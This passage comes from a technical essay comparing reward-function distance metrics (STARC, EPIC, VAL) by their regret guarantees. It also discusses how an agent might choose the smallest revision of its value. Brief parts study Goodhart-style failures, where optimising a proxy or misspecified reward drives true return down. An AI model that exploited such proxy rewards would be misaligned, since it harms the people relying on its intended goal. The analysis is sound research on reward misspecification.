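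The loss on such a walk is the length of the old reward vector times the length of the walk times sin θ. The worst walk in the example runs from the mixture of A and B at (0.2, 0.8, 0) to the corner C at (0, 0, 1), a length of 1.296. The centred old reward has length 3.742, and the angle between the two values is 21.8 degrees, with a sine of 0.371. The loss is therefore 3.742 × 1.296 × 0.371 = 1.8, the regret found above.

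The completeness proof shows that this walk is possible in every environment. The polytope always contains a ball of some diameter ε within the space that the policies fill. Two policies at opposite ends of the ball can have equal returns under R₂, while their returns under R₁ differ by ε sin θ times the length of R₁'s projection onto that space. The rest of the proof shows that θ is at least a constant multiple of the STARC distance, and that the length is at least a constant multiple of the range. The largest circle inside the triangle has a diameter of 0.816, which guarantees a regret of 1.13, or 0.23 of the range. Even here, the guaranteed regret is more than a third below the true figure.

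The soundness proof begins like the proof of EPIC's regret bound, but it uses the largest difference between the normalised rewards on any transition instead of an average over a coverage distribution. The loss is therefore at most a constant times the STARC distance times the size of c(R₁).

The last step is to replace that size with the range between the best and worst returns. After canonicalisation, the range is a norm, because zero is the only remaining reward function that gives all policies the same return. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other, so the size is at most a constant times the range.

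Karwowski and colleagues measure distance by the angle between the projected reward vectors, which is a STARC metric. They optimised policies for proxy reward functions at various angles from a true one, gradually increasing the optimisation pressure. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true return ended below its peak, as Goodhart's law predicts. In their smallest example, this drop occurred once the angle passed a threshold and the optimal policy jumped to another corner of the polytope. For an agent that always optimises fully, regret therefore rises in jumps as the angle grows, whereas worst-case regret over all pairs of policies rises smoothly from zero.

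### Where EPIC falls short

EPIC follows the same three steps if it uses the same distributions for canonicalisation and coverage, because the Pearson distance is then half a weighted L2 distance between normalised rewards. However, EPIC's canonicalisation removes shaping but leaves redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues prove that no distance of this kind is sound if it does so.

EPIC does have a regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues extend it from optimal policies to any pair with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁):

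J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · ‖R₁‖₂ · D

The same constant U works in every environment with the given states and actions, which is impossible for any STARC metric. But this bound multiplies the distance D by the size of the reward function, whereas soundness multiplies the distance by the range of achievable returns, and the size can be huge even when the range is tiny.

This example uses the same agent as before, which can either try for A, ending up at C one time in four, or simply take B. The reward functions below give large rewards for chance outcomes and almost none for the agent's choice.

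| | Success | Slip | Average for trying | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 100.01 | −299.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| R₂ | 99.99 | −300.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

R₁ favours trying and R₂ favours B, so they rank all policies in opposite orders, and an agent that follows the wrong one loses everything it could have gained. But their rewards are almost identical. With four states, two actions and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between them is below 0.0001. The EPIC bound holds because the loss is only a hundredth of a point, even though this is the full difference between the best and worst policies. VAL averages over the random outcomes and puts R₁ and R₂ at distance 2, the maximum.

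R₁ and R₂ disagree completely about the things the agent can affect. A defender of EPIC could reply that losing a hundredth of a point hardly matters when other rewards are in the hundreds, but a reward function has no natural unit, and no policy can affect those large rewards. The reply is stronger if the odds of slipping might change, because the large rewards would then affect the choice.

The appendix to *STARC* shows that EPIC is not complete, using a pair of reward functions similar to Skalse and Abate's counterexample. Only one action earns any reward. Under R₁, it earns 1 if the agent stays put and a small positive amount ε if the agent moves to a second state. R₂ swaps these two rewards. As in the original counterexample, R₁ and R₂ order policies identically in every environment.

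Shaping and scaling cannot turn R₁ into R₂, so their EPIC distance is positive. Completeness would then require some regret, but there is none, so no positive L works. The distance can also exceed the 0.71 between unrelated reward functions. With two states, two actions, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, it is 0.76.

### How well the distances track regret

A guarantee with unknown constants is little help in predicting how a distance behaves on ordinary reward functions, so Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics, including regret itself. They combined six treatments of the raw rewards (one of which left them unchanged) with seven normalisations and six ways of measuring distance, leaving out a few combinations that would not converge.

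They tested these in 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of reward functions and moved from one function to the other in 16 equal steps, comparing the starting point with every step, for a total of 49,152 comparisons. They used intermediate steps because two random reward functions with thousands of entries are almost always nearly at right angles, so random pairs alone would have given few small distances to test. For each comparison, they took each function's optimal policy, calculated its regret under the other function as a share of that function's range, and averaged the two results. This average is a milder measure than the worst-case regret in the theorems.

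The table shows how strongly the distances correlated with this regret. VALPotential is a variant of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution. The last two columns cover only the versions that normalise.

| Canonicalisation | L2 for both size and distance | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
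| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

With the L2 norm for both steps, VAL did better than EPIC and DARD, and switching to the L1 norm raised its correlation with regret to 0.873. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls the improvement marginal. That seems too harsh, because the squared correlations show that EPIC accounts for 61 per cent of the variation in regret and VAL with the L1 norm accounts for 76 per cent.

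Part of the improvement comes from the choice of norm rather than from canonicalisation. EPIC and DARD did much better with norms that weight each transition by its probability, and DARD with its best norms beat VAL with the L2 norm. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from VALPotential, which isn't a STARC metric. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting has much the same effect as removing redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions no weight and unlikely ones little.

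VAL's clearer advantage is that it is hard to misuse. With normalised rewards, its correlation never fell below 0.707, whereas a bad choice of norms made every other method in the table almost useless. Normalisation was essential, since without it VAL's correlation was at most 0.171. The distances with correlations from 0.707 to 0.873 are all STARC metrics with the same guarantees, so the uniqueness theorem leaves that much variation open.

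The test probably favoured VAL. The random reward functions gave an independent reward to every possible next state of an action, so much of the difference between them was redistribution, which only VAL fully removes. Reward functions that people write or learn often depend less on the next state, so EPIC's disadvantage might be smaller for them.

In Reacher, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, when the true distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise that always adds to the total. That can't account for all the errors in Reacher, because the estimate for a reward function and its exact opposite was 1.71, below the true distance of 2. Independent noise in the two reward functions fits both errors, because it weakens any correlation between them, positive or negative, and so moves every estimate towards √2 (about 1.41),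 the distance between unrelated functions. Noisy estimates therefore understate large changes of value as well as overstating small ones.

### Finite worlds, one agent and strict regret

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. The soundness proof needs this assumption when it replaces one norm with another, because two norms on an infinite-dimensional space can differ by an unlimited factor. One can still calculate VAL in a continuous environment such as Reacher, but without a proof that a small distance limits regret. Even a finite environment may have so many states that the constants have little practical use.

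The theory also covers only one agent in an environment with a fixed transition function. Skalse and colleagues consider several interacting agents the most interesting extension. If other agents respond when one agent changes its policy, the transition probabilities that agent faces depend on its policy, and its possible policies may no longer form a single polytope on which return is linear.

The last restriction is the strict notion of regret. Swapping the rewards for B and C has a worst-case regret of 0.36, yet an agent that optimises perfectly goes to A before and after the swap and loses nothing. The worst case involves moving from a mixture of A and B to always choosing C, which such an agent would never do. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive distances. But an agent revising its own goal has good reason to keep the strict criterion, because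 A may later become unavailable.

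## Choosing the smallest revision of a value

Suppose an agent can't keep its old reward function R₀ and has a set of acceptable replacements. The set may come from a correction, such as "B must be at least as good as A", or from several ways of translating an old goal into a new model of the world. The smallest revision is the R in this set with the least distance d(R₀, R). The distance is used only to choose from the set, not to decide which replacements are acceptable.

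An agent choosing between replacements needs to know which one is nearer, and an error of a factor of two in the distance can easily reverse the answer. Such an error seldom matters to someone checking a learned reward function, who only wants to know roughly how far it is from the truth.

### What theories of revision minimise

Logicians have studied the same kind of choice for beliefs. *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (Dalal, 1988) represents beliefs by the possible worlds they allow, where each basic statement is either true or false in a given world. When new information contradicts the beliefs, the agent moves to the worlds that fit the information and differ from the old ones in the fewest basic statements. Suppose the agent believes both a and b, then learns that at least one of them is false. Changing one statement is enough, so the agent concludes that exactly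 one is false. Under four earlier methods that Dalal discusses, the agent would conclude only that at least one is false, and so would lose more of its old beliefs. *Minimal Change in Modal Logic S5* calls Dalal's method the most prominent in its family.

Counting changed statements gives a numerical, symmetric distance, but revision requires neither property. In *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision*, Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999) require only a ranking of which of any two worlds is closer. Closeness can also depend on direction. For example, if a test detects a fault reliably but often gives false alarms, "no fault" seems remote to an agent whose machine is faulty, while "fault" seems close to an agent whose machine is sound. They also observe that the triangle inequality holds trivially if every non-zero distance lies between 0.5 and 1, because no distance can then exceed the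 sum of two others.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a model of preference change that keeps as many pairwise comparisons as possible. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, tests it on a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three strict orders of the cuisines fit the new preference. Two of them each reverse two of the original comparisons, and the third reverses all three, so Hansson's model rejects it.

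| Approach | What it minimises | Must closeness be symmetric? | Must it be numerical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal | basic statements that change | yes | yes |
| Lehmann and colleagues | any ranked closeness between worlds | no | no |
| Hansson | pairwise preferences gained or lost | yes | yes |
| STARC | distance between standardised rewards | yes | yes |

Grüne-Yanoff also tries a measure that adds up the changes in how desirable each option is, and by this measure all three new orders are equally far from the old one. STARC metrics disagree in the same way, depending on which norm they use. If the options are evenly spaced, with old rewards of (1, 0, −1), a STARC metric that uses the L2 norm gives a distance of 1.73 for the two milder revisions and 2 for the full reversal, while one that uses the L1 norm gives 2 for all three.

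Grüne-Yanoff favours counting the pairs of outcomes whose order is reversed, because a revision seems larger when the agent has to change more judgements. But the count ignores the strength of preferences. Replacing the rewards (4, 0, −1) with (4, 3, −1) reverses no pairs, yet the worst-case regret is 60 per cent of the reward range.

### Two metrics, two nearest values

Even after we take strength into account, we still have to choose a metric, and that choice can decide which candidate is nearest. Let the old value, after centring, be (3, −1, −2) for outcomes A, B and C, and let the candidates be P = (1, 0, −1) and Q = (20, −13, −7). P keeps the order of the outcomes but moves B from a fifth of the way between worst and best to halfway. Q keeps A well above the other two but swaps the order of B and C.

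| Candidate | L2 distance | L1 distance | Worst-case regret, as a share of the old range |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1, 0, −1) | 0.332 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Q = (20, −13, −7) | 0.360 | 0.317 | 0.345 |

P is nearer to the old value by L2 and Q is nearer by L1, when the same norm is used to scale each reward function to size 1 and to measure the distance. Scaled by L1, the old value is (0.5, −0.167, −0.333), P is (0.5, 0, −0.5) and Q is (0.5, −0.325, −0.175). P differs from the old value by 0.167 on each of B and C, and Q differs by 0.158 on each.

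Both distances are STARC metrics, so by the uniqueness theorem each is within a constant factor of the other. But which candidate is nearest depends only on the order of the distances from R₀, and the theorem does not guarantee that both metrics give the same order.

The completeness and soundness constants, L and U, do limit how bad the choice can be. They bound worst-case regret W by L·d ≤ W ≤ U·d, so if the agent picks X because it is at least as near as Y, then

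W(X) ≤ U·d(X) ≤ U·d(Y) ≤ (U/L)·W(Y)

The nearest candidate has at most U/L times the regret of any other. For three certain outcomes and the L2 norm, U/L is about 2.3, which is tolerable.

It can be much larger when there are more outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose any of 100 outcomes, and its old value gives 1 to half of them and −1 to the rest. One candidate lowers a single good outcome to −1. Another raises half of the good outcomes and half of the bad ones by 0.3, and lowers the others by 0.3. Under L2, the first candidate is nearer, at 0.20 against 0.29. But the first candidate treats one good outcome as no better than the bad ones, so an agent guided by it could lose the whole range of the old value. An agent guided by the second could lose at most 30 per cent of that range.

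### Using regret to choose

One way to avoid an arbitrary norm is to choose one with a direct meaning. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst expected returns can measure both size and distance. Each value is scaled to have a gap of 1, and the distance between two values is the most they differ on how much better one policy is than another. P is 0.300 from the old value, and Q is 0.382 from it.

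The soundness constant for this metric is 1 in every finite environment. If the new value ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, the old value can favour π₁ by no more than the largest disagreement between the two values, so worst-case regret never exceeds the distance. It is also at least half the distance, which can be shown by a longer argument that mixes pairs of policies. The revision with the smallest distance therefore has at most twice the lowest worst-case regret among the candidates, however many outcomes there are.

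An agent could also minimise worst-case regret directly. In a finite environment with a known transition function, calculating it for one candidate is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Linear programming duality turns it into

W(R₀, R) = min over λ ≥ 0 of range(R₀ − λR) / range(R₀)

where range means the best expected return minus the worst. The formula scales the new value to match the old one as well as possible, then measures what is left over. For P, the best scale is λ = 2.5, which leaves (0.5, −1, 0.5). The range of that remainder is 1.5, or 0.30 of the old range of 5. This is the loss when an agent gives up a coin toss between A and C for a certain B, which P ranks equally.

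The formula scales only the new value, so the result can depend on which value is used as the standard. Worst-case regret happens to be the same in both directions when there are three certain outcomes, but it can differ when there are four.

| Candidate | Regret judged by the old value | Regret judged by the new value |
|---|---|---|
| S = (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| T = (1, 2, 1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

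An agent that judges each revision by the old value picks S, and one that judges each revision by the new value picks T. S scores badly by its own standard because the old value ranks B and C equally, whereas S ranks B among the best outcomes and C among the worst. An agent still following the old value might trade B for C and lose everything that is worth having under S.

For a principle of minimal change, it seems right to measure distance by regret under the old value, which is what the agent may give up by changing. Regret under the new value is what the agent may lose by refusing to change, so it is a reason to revise. A symmetric distance can't separate these two losses, and Lehmann and colleagues' theory shows that choosing a single nearest value doesn't require symmetry.

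### When there is no nearest value, or more than one

After standardisation, all reward functions except total indifference lie on the surface of a sphere (a distorted one, for norms other than L2). A nearest value always exists if the acceptable part of that surface includes its boundary. Otherwise, there may be none. Suppose the old value is (3, −1, −2) and B must become strictly better than A. By L2, the nearest value that ties them is (1, 1, −2), at a distance of 0.83, but a tie isn't acceptable. The value (1, 1.1, −2.1) is acceptable, but (1, 1.01, −2.01) is closer to the old value, and there is always another that is closer still, so no acceptable value is nearest. Lehmann and colleagues assume that this problem doesn't arise when they deal with infinite sets.

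Requiring B to beat A by at least one point doesn't rule out near-ties, because the distance ignores scale. A reward function that gives A 1000, B 1001 and the third option −2001 meets the requirement, but the gap between A and B is tiny relative to the range of rewards, and larger rewards can make it smaller still. The required margin has to be a fraction of that range.

Another problem is that the smallest revision can be total indifference, which satisfies any requirement that one outcome be at least as good as another. Under the L2 metric, indifference is at distance 1 from every preference. Suppose the diner with rewards of (1, 0, −1) must come to like Chinese food at least as much as Afghan. Every other acceptable value is at least 1.41 away, so the smallest revision is to stop caring where to eat. Indifference is the smallest revision whenever it is acceptable and all the acceptable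 preferences are more than 60 degrees from the old one. An agent can avoid this by excluding indifference explicitly or by choosing the revision by worst-case regret, which gives indifference the maximum score of 1.

Regret has a drawback here too, because it can't distinguish the mild revisions from the full reversal. The old value ranks Afghan food best and Chinese worst, so any revision that makes Chinese at least as good as Afghan could lead the diner to choose the food the old value ranks worst. All the revisions the diner is considering therefore have a regret of 1.

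Ties can also occur between definite preferences. Suppose an agent with rewards of (1, 0, −1) for A, B and C has to swap either the top two outcomes or the bottom two. The candidates are (0, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0), which are equally far from the old rewards in L2 distance. Averaging them gives (0.5, 0, −0.5), which is half the old rewards and so represents the same preferences the agent had to give up.

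Dalal's principle of fairness forbids an arbitrary choice between tied candidates and suggests keeping only what they share. Here both candidates rank A above C, so the agent would keep that preference and leave B's place open. A single reward function cannot express such a value, because it gives every outcome a definite number. Hansson's model avoids this problem by allowing a set of preference relations and counting only the preferences they all share. The natural distance-based methods in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* have a related difficulty, since they return a result in a different format from the preferences they started with.

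The norm affects how common ties are. Under L1, the candidates S and T are both at distance 1 from (2, 1, 1, 0), and so is every weighted average of their standardised versions. Under L2, S is nearer, at 0.77 compared with 1 for T. Ties cannot occur under L2 if adding or rescaling acceptable values always gives another acceptable value and at least one acceptable value is less than 90 degrees from the old value. This is because if two values were tied for nearest, their standardised average would be nearer still.

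### Many small revisions

Many small revisions can move an agent's value far from where it started. On the circle of preferences over three outcomes, 180 steps of one degree turn a value into its exact opposite. Each step has an L2 distance of 0.017 and a worst-case regret of at most 2 per cent, judged by the value held just before that step. This is consistent with the triangle inequality, because the steps add up to 3.14 and the final distance is 2. The inequality limits total drift only if the sum of the steps is also limited.

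A series of small revisions can also take the agent farther from its old value than a single revision would. Suppose three values on the circle seem acceptable, at 30 and 95 degrees clockwise from the old value and at 40 degrees anticlockwise. The agent moves to the one at 30 degrees, then learns that this value is unacceptable too. From there, the value at 95 degrees is 65 degrees away and the anticlockwise one is 70, so it moves to the value at 95. If it had known at the start that the value at 30 was unacceptable, it would have chosen the anticlockwise one, only 40 degrees from the old value.

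Distance-based belief revision has the same weakness. Logicians have proposed a rule that learning something weak and then something stronger should lead to the same beliefs as learning only the stronger thing. Lehmann and colleagues point out that some distance-based revisions break this rule. They also think it reasonable to suppose that an agent's state includes the history of its revisions, although their own theory revises only the current beliefs.

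For values, the obvious remedy is to store the original and measure every candidate from it. In the example, the agent would go back past its starting point to the value 40 degrees anticlockwise. A cap on the distance from the original would also stop the slow reversal. But if the original is fixed, the agent must keep measuring from the earliest value even after a revision has corrected that value's mistakes. If the agent resets the original after each justified correction, drift can start again from the new one.

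### The case for minimal change

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for not changing preferences unnecessarily. Revision takes effort, because the agent has to work out the consequences and then live by them. Existing preferences store the results of past reasoning, even when the agent has forgotten the reasons. And long-term plans and personal identity depend on preferences being somewhat stable.

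Saving effort is a weak reason to prefer the smallest revision when an agent's value is a list of numbers, since replacing all of them takes little more effort than replacing one. Preserving past reasoning is a stronger reason. A reward function may contain judgements that designers tested over years without recording why they made them, and a replacement that satisfies one correction could discard hundreds of those judgements. The smallest revision keeps as many of them as the correction allows, weighted by how much they affect the agent's choices.

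An agent that still holds its old value and has to choose a successor has a reason to limit regret, meaning the loss by the old value's standard, even if it has no general respect for the past. It may not know which options will be available or how thoroughly its successor will optimise, so it has reason to care about the worst case. On this view, minimal change is a cautious way of pursuing the agent's existing goal rather than an extra principle added to it. STARC metrics approximate worst-case regret with a known kind of error, while counts of reversed preferences and raw differences between reward numbers do not.

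The argument needs that uncertainty. An agent sure that its successor will always choose A has no reason to prefer P to Q.

### The case against

The regret argument assumes that the old value is a good standard for judging revisions. But an agent often revises its value because it has found a mistake, and closeness to a mistaken value is no reason to prefer a revision. If the old reward function gave a high score to something harmful, giving up that harm would add to the regret. The acceptable set can exclude candidates that repeat the mistake, but the mistake still affects which of the remaining candidates has the least regret.

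The smallest revision also tends to only just satisfy a correction, because the nearest acceptable value normally lies on the boundary of the acceptable set. If an agent with the value (3, −1, −2) learns that B is at least as good as A, it moves to (1, 1, −2), a tie, even if the evidence suggests that B is far better. Building the strength of the evidence into the acceptable set would fix this, but then the new value would depend mostly on the evidence and little on the distance.

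Distances also don't account for the reasons behind preferences. In Grüne-Yanoff's example, the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants might both have a Pakistani chef. Someone who came to prefer Chinese food to Afghan would then have a reason to prefer it to Bangladeshi as well, and the full reversal that is excessive under Hansson's model would be the more coherent response. A reward function contains only scores, so the smallest revision would be the same for two agents with the same scores but different reasons.

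*Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1991) objects that leading theories of belief revision set unnecessarily strong standards for a correct revision, and reconstructs those theories using an economic standard of rationality. Under such a standard, an agent can choose the belief revision that best serves its goals, whether or not it is the smallest. The standard is harder to apply to values, because the goals used to judge the revision are themselves changing. Still, the objection means that anyone who treats smallness as good in itself needs to justify doing so.

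These objections are decisive against a rule of always picking the nearest value, but they have less force against Grüne-Yanoff's weaker principle, under which an agent may keep a preference only until it has better reasons, or equally good ones, to give it up. The agent would then use distance to choose among candidates that its reasons support equally well. For P and Q, even this limited use requires deciding whether L1, L2 or regret is the right measure, and only regret comes with an explanation of why the result should matter to the agent.

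## What a small distance can hide

Choosing a measure doesn't establish what its distances mean. An agent can reverse almost everything it does even when its reward function has moved a distance close to zero. Two values can also be the maximum distance apart when nobody watching the agent could distinguish them.

### When the options change

Suppose an agent changes its rewards for outcomes A, B and C from (1, 0, −1) to (1, −1, 0). The correlation between the old and new rewards is 0.5, so the Pearson distance is √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5. Removing A from the comparison raises the distance to its maximum of 1, and removing either B or C lowers it to 0.

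| Outcomes within reach | Old rewards | New rewards | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | 0.5 |
| B and C | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| A and B | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| A and C | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

An agent that measures the revision while C is unavailable finds no change. If C later becomes available and A doesn't, the agent will do the opposite of what it would have done under its old value.

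Gleave and colleagues left the transition function out of EPIC to guard against changes in the environment. Skalse and colleagues don't see dependence on the transition function as a meaningful limitation. VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action, which any agent that learns by trial and error can collect, and anyone worried about a new environment can use its transitions instead. The definition of regret also supports their position. Regret is always a loss of return in a particular environment, so a distance that ignores the environment can't track it closely.

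EPIC's independence from the environment's transition dynamics has a serious drawback. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that S′-redistribution alone can turn any reward function into two others whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1, even though both order all policies identically in the environment that defines the redistribution.

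Neither side quite meets the needs of an agent that doesn't know where it will have to act. The agent can't sample an environment it hasn't reached, and a guarantee for every conceivable environment is too weak to be useful. A natural compromise is to average a STARC distance over the environments the agent thinks likely, since an average of pseudometrics is also a pseudometric. If A has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable, the revision above has an average distance of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Taking the maximum would be too strict, because if any two outcomes might be the only ones left, reversing a single pair would put two values at distance 1, even if the pair was almost tied.

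### One outcome that dwarfs the rest

Let C be a disaster, and suppose the agent's rewards for A, B and C change from (1, 0, −1000) to (0, 1, −1000). The Pearson distance is only 0.0009, yet an agent that can easily avoid C now reverses every ordinary choice, picking B wherever it used to pick A. Worst-case regret is also small, at 0.2 per cent of the range between best and worst, because the disaster accounts for nearly all of that range.

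The distance can be defended, because most of this value is its attitude to C, which the revision leaves alone. The replacement (1, 0, −1) keeps A above B but makes the disaster only a mild nuisance. It lies 0.26 from the old value, about 300 times as far as the swap. An agent with these rewards would give up a certain B for a 51 per cent chance of A and a 49 per cent chance of C. By the old value, that gamble is about 490 points worse than B, whereas B is only one point worse than A.

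The defence works only if the agent might face such gambles. If it never does, the swap loses everything at stake, and (1, 0, −1) loses nothing. The measured distance then depends mainly on how often the comparison includes C. In the table below, the weight not given to C is split equally between A and B.

| Share of C in the comparison | Pearson distance for the swap |
|---|---|
| One in three | 0.0009 |
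| One in a thousand | 0.016 |
| One in a million | 0.45 |
| None | 1 |

In a sample of a thousand outcomes, the distance is therefore 0.016 if the sample happens to contain one disaster and 1 if it contains none. The two reward functions look unrelated, at a distance of 0.71, only when C makes up about one in four million outcomes.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats a lower EPIC distance from the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. When stakes are this uneven, that rule would favour a model that gets every everyday choice wrong. Reporting the distance both with and without the disaster guards against this. Here the two distances are 0.0009 and 1, which together describe the revision accurately.

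### How strongly the agent holds a value

All these distances treat R and 100R as identical. That is right for an agent that perfectly optimises a single reward function, but designers often build a reward function by adding several parts. Suppose the two parts are R = (1, 0, −1) and Q = (−10, 0, 10). Their sum is (−9, 0, 9), so the agent goes to C. If R grows to 100R, the sum becomes (90, 0, −90) and the agent goes to A. The distance between R and 100R is zero, but the distance between the two sums is the largest possible.

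Measuring the total fixes this when the parts share a unit, as they do when one designer wrote both. It doesn't help an agent that is unsure which of two values is correct and has no common unit for them.

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with moral theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider someone who is unsure which theory is true and wants the option with the best average score, weighted by how likely each theory is. Halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong according to average utilitarianism, while refusing to do so is wrong according to total utilitarianism. Neither theory determines which wrong is greater. The paper tentatively favours variance normalisation, which rescales the theories so that their scores have the same variance across options,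 with the aim of giving equally likely theories equal influence on the decision.

For a single choice among equally weighted outcomes, this is the same as dividing a centred reward vector by its L2 length. EPIC also does this when it computes the correlation, using the coverage distribution as the weights. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take their weights from the probabilities the person gave to each option before learning anything about the world, so that new evidence doesn't keep changing how the theories compare.

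They reject giving every theory the same range between best and worst. Their example is a person with 99 per cent confidence in a utilitarianism whose extremes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save the person's family. With equal ranges, the lie counts as much as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so even a 1 per cent chance that lying is forbidden outweighs saving the family. This example suggests that scaling by range is a poor way to add values together, however well it works for measuring regret.

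Critics of giving moral theories equal say can reply that some theories have higher stakes than others, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory. The paper answers with the example of a view that permits a lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If that view and utilitarianism put the same value on a life, someone who gives the view a probability of one in a million should still almost never lie. Ignoring the strength of each theory's values prevents such an improbable view from dominating the decision. But if a designer has deliberately made safety worth a hundred times as much as speed, that ratio is part of the value, and a distance that compares the parts but ignores their relative strength will miss any change in the ratio.

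The scale also has to stay fixed from one decision to the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that rescaling the theories for each decision leads to circular choices. Suppose three equally likely theories rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. When only two options are available, rescaling gives every theory the same gap between them, so the option most theories prefer wins. A person who follows this rule chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. STARC metrics rescale rewards within one environment, so an agent that used them to combine values would need to set the scale once and keep it when its options changed.

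Strength matters even for a single reward function if the agent makes mistakes. A common model of an imperfect agent is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected return. At a standard noise level, an agent choosing between rewards of 1 and 0 picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying both rewards by 100 produces a reward function at zero distance from the original, but an agent with the new rewards practically never errs.

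### Faint preferences

Normalised distances jump at indifference, so even the smallest preference is as far as possible from its reverse. For example, suppose one reward function gives option A 0.001 and option B 0, and another swaps the two rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks A with probability 0.50025 under the first and 0.49975 under the second. An observer would need to watch about 16 million choices to be reasonably confident which reward function the agent had.

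Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem for inferring values from behaviour. It arises in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward function, such as Boltzmann rationality. However small the measurement error, there are two reward functions whose policies differ by less than that error but whose STARC distance is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

A small distance can hide a reversed ranking of policies even when both rewards are large. The rewards (100.001, 100, 99.999) and (99.999, 100, 100.001) both have length 173.2. They rank policies in opposite orders, yet an imperfect agent behaves almost identically under both. A rule excluding small rewards would have to measure their size after canonicalisation, which removes the constant 100.

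The jump suits a perfect optimiser, but an agent whose rewards are estimates could instead divide each canonical reward by its length or a fixed threshold, whichever is larger. With a threshold of 0.1, the rewards (0.001, 0, −0.001) and their reverse are 0.014 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. This distance is still a pseudometric, but for values below the threshold it depends on the unit of reward. The agent must therefore know how large a reward has to be to matter, and normalisation was meant to make that kind of information about strength unnecessary.

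### Inferring a value from slightly wrong assumptions

A program that infers a reward function from someone's behaviour has to assume how behaviour follows from reward, and the assumption is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function may lie more than ε from the true one, on their STARC scale from 0 to 1. For Boltzmann rationality, they find that an error in the assumption is tolerable if and only if the person always behaves as the program assumes they would under some reward function within ε of the true one.

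Errors about the amount of noise pass this test, since noise trades off against strength and the distance ignores strength, but errors about the discount factor fail it, however small they are. Suppose a person can go straight to a goal or through a halfway point, and discounts later rewards by 0.91 a step, while the program assumes 0.90. The program finds a reward function that fits the behaviour. Now alter that function to give 180 points less for reaching the halfway point and 200 more for leaving it. At 0.90 the changes cancel out, because 0.9 × 200 = 180, so both functions fit the behaviour equally well. At 0.91 the detour gains 182 − 180 = 2 points. If the direct route was ahead by 1 point under the original function, the detour is ahead by 1 under the altered one.

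The distance between the two candidates, measured with the person's own discount factor, is therefore 1. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them is 0.5 or more from the true reward function, and the person's behaviour doesn't show which. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever actions affect what happens next, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more.

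They prove the same for errors in the transition function, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. Suppose the program uses a failure rate of 25 per cent for attempts at A, when the true rate is 26 per cent. Adding 50 points for success and deducting 150 for failure leaves the expected value of an attempt unchanged at the 25 per cent rate, but lowers it by 2 points at the true rate. The same problem could arise for an agent that learned its reward function under one estimate of the odds and then corrected the estimate.

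The paper overstates its result by describing 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions. Unrelated reward functions are 0.71 apart by its own formula, and 0.5 is the distance between (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). A distance of 0.5 is still a serious error. The proofs also rely on extreme cases, such as rewards of 180 and 200 that nearly cancel to leave a preference worth 1 point. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the search to plausible reward functions might avoid these cases, if the true one is among them.

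### Optimising a reward function that seems close

A small error on training data guarantees even less. Suppose the true rewards for outcomes A, B and C are (1, 0, −1), and a program learns (1, 0, 2) from data in which C appears once in 10,000 examples and A and B equally often in the rest. The average error is only 0.0003. The Pearson distance is 0.03 on the training data, but 0.87 when the three outcomes are weighted equally. An agent that optimises the learned rewards always goes to C, where it gets a true reward of −1 instead of the 1 it would get at A.

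This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, because the bound's coverage factor K is about 10,000 here. Once the agent optimises the learned rewards, it always reaches outcome C, and the average error in those rewards rises from 0.0003 to 3.

Karwowski and colleagues found that true return fell on the way to the optimum in about a fifth of their experiments. True return can also rise only to a low level and stay there, which is also a danger, but they didn't count this as a drop.

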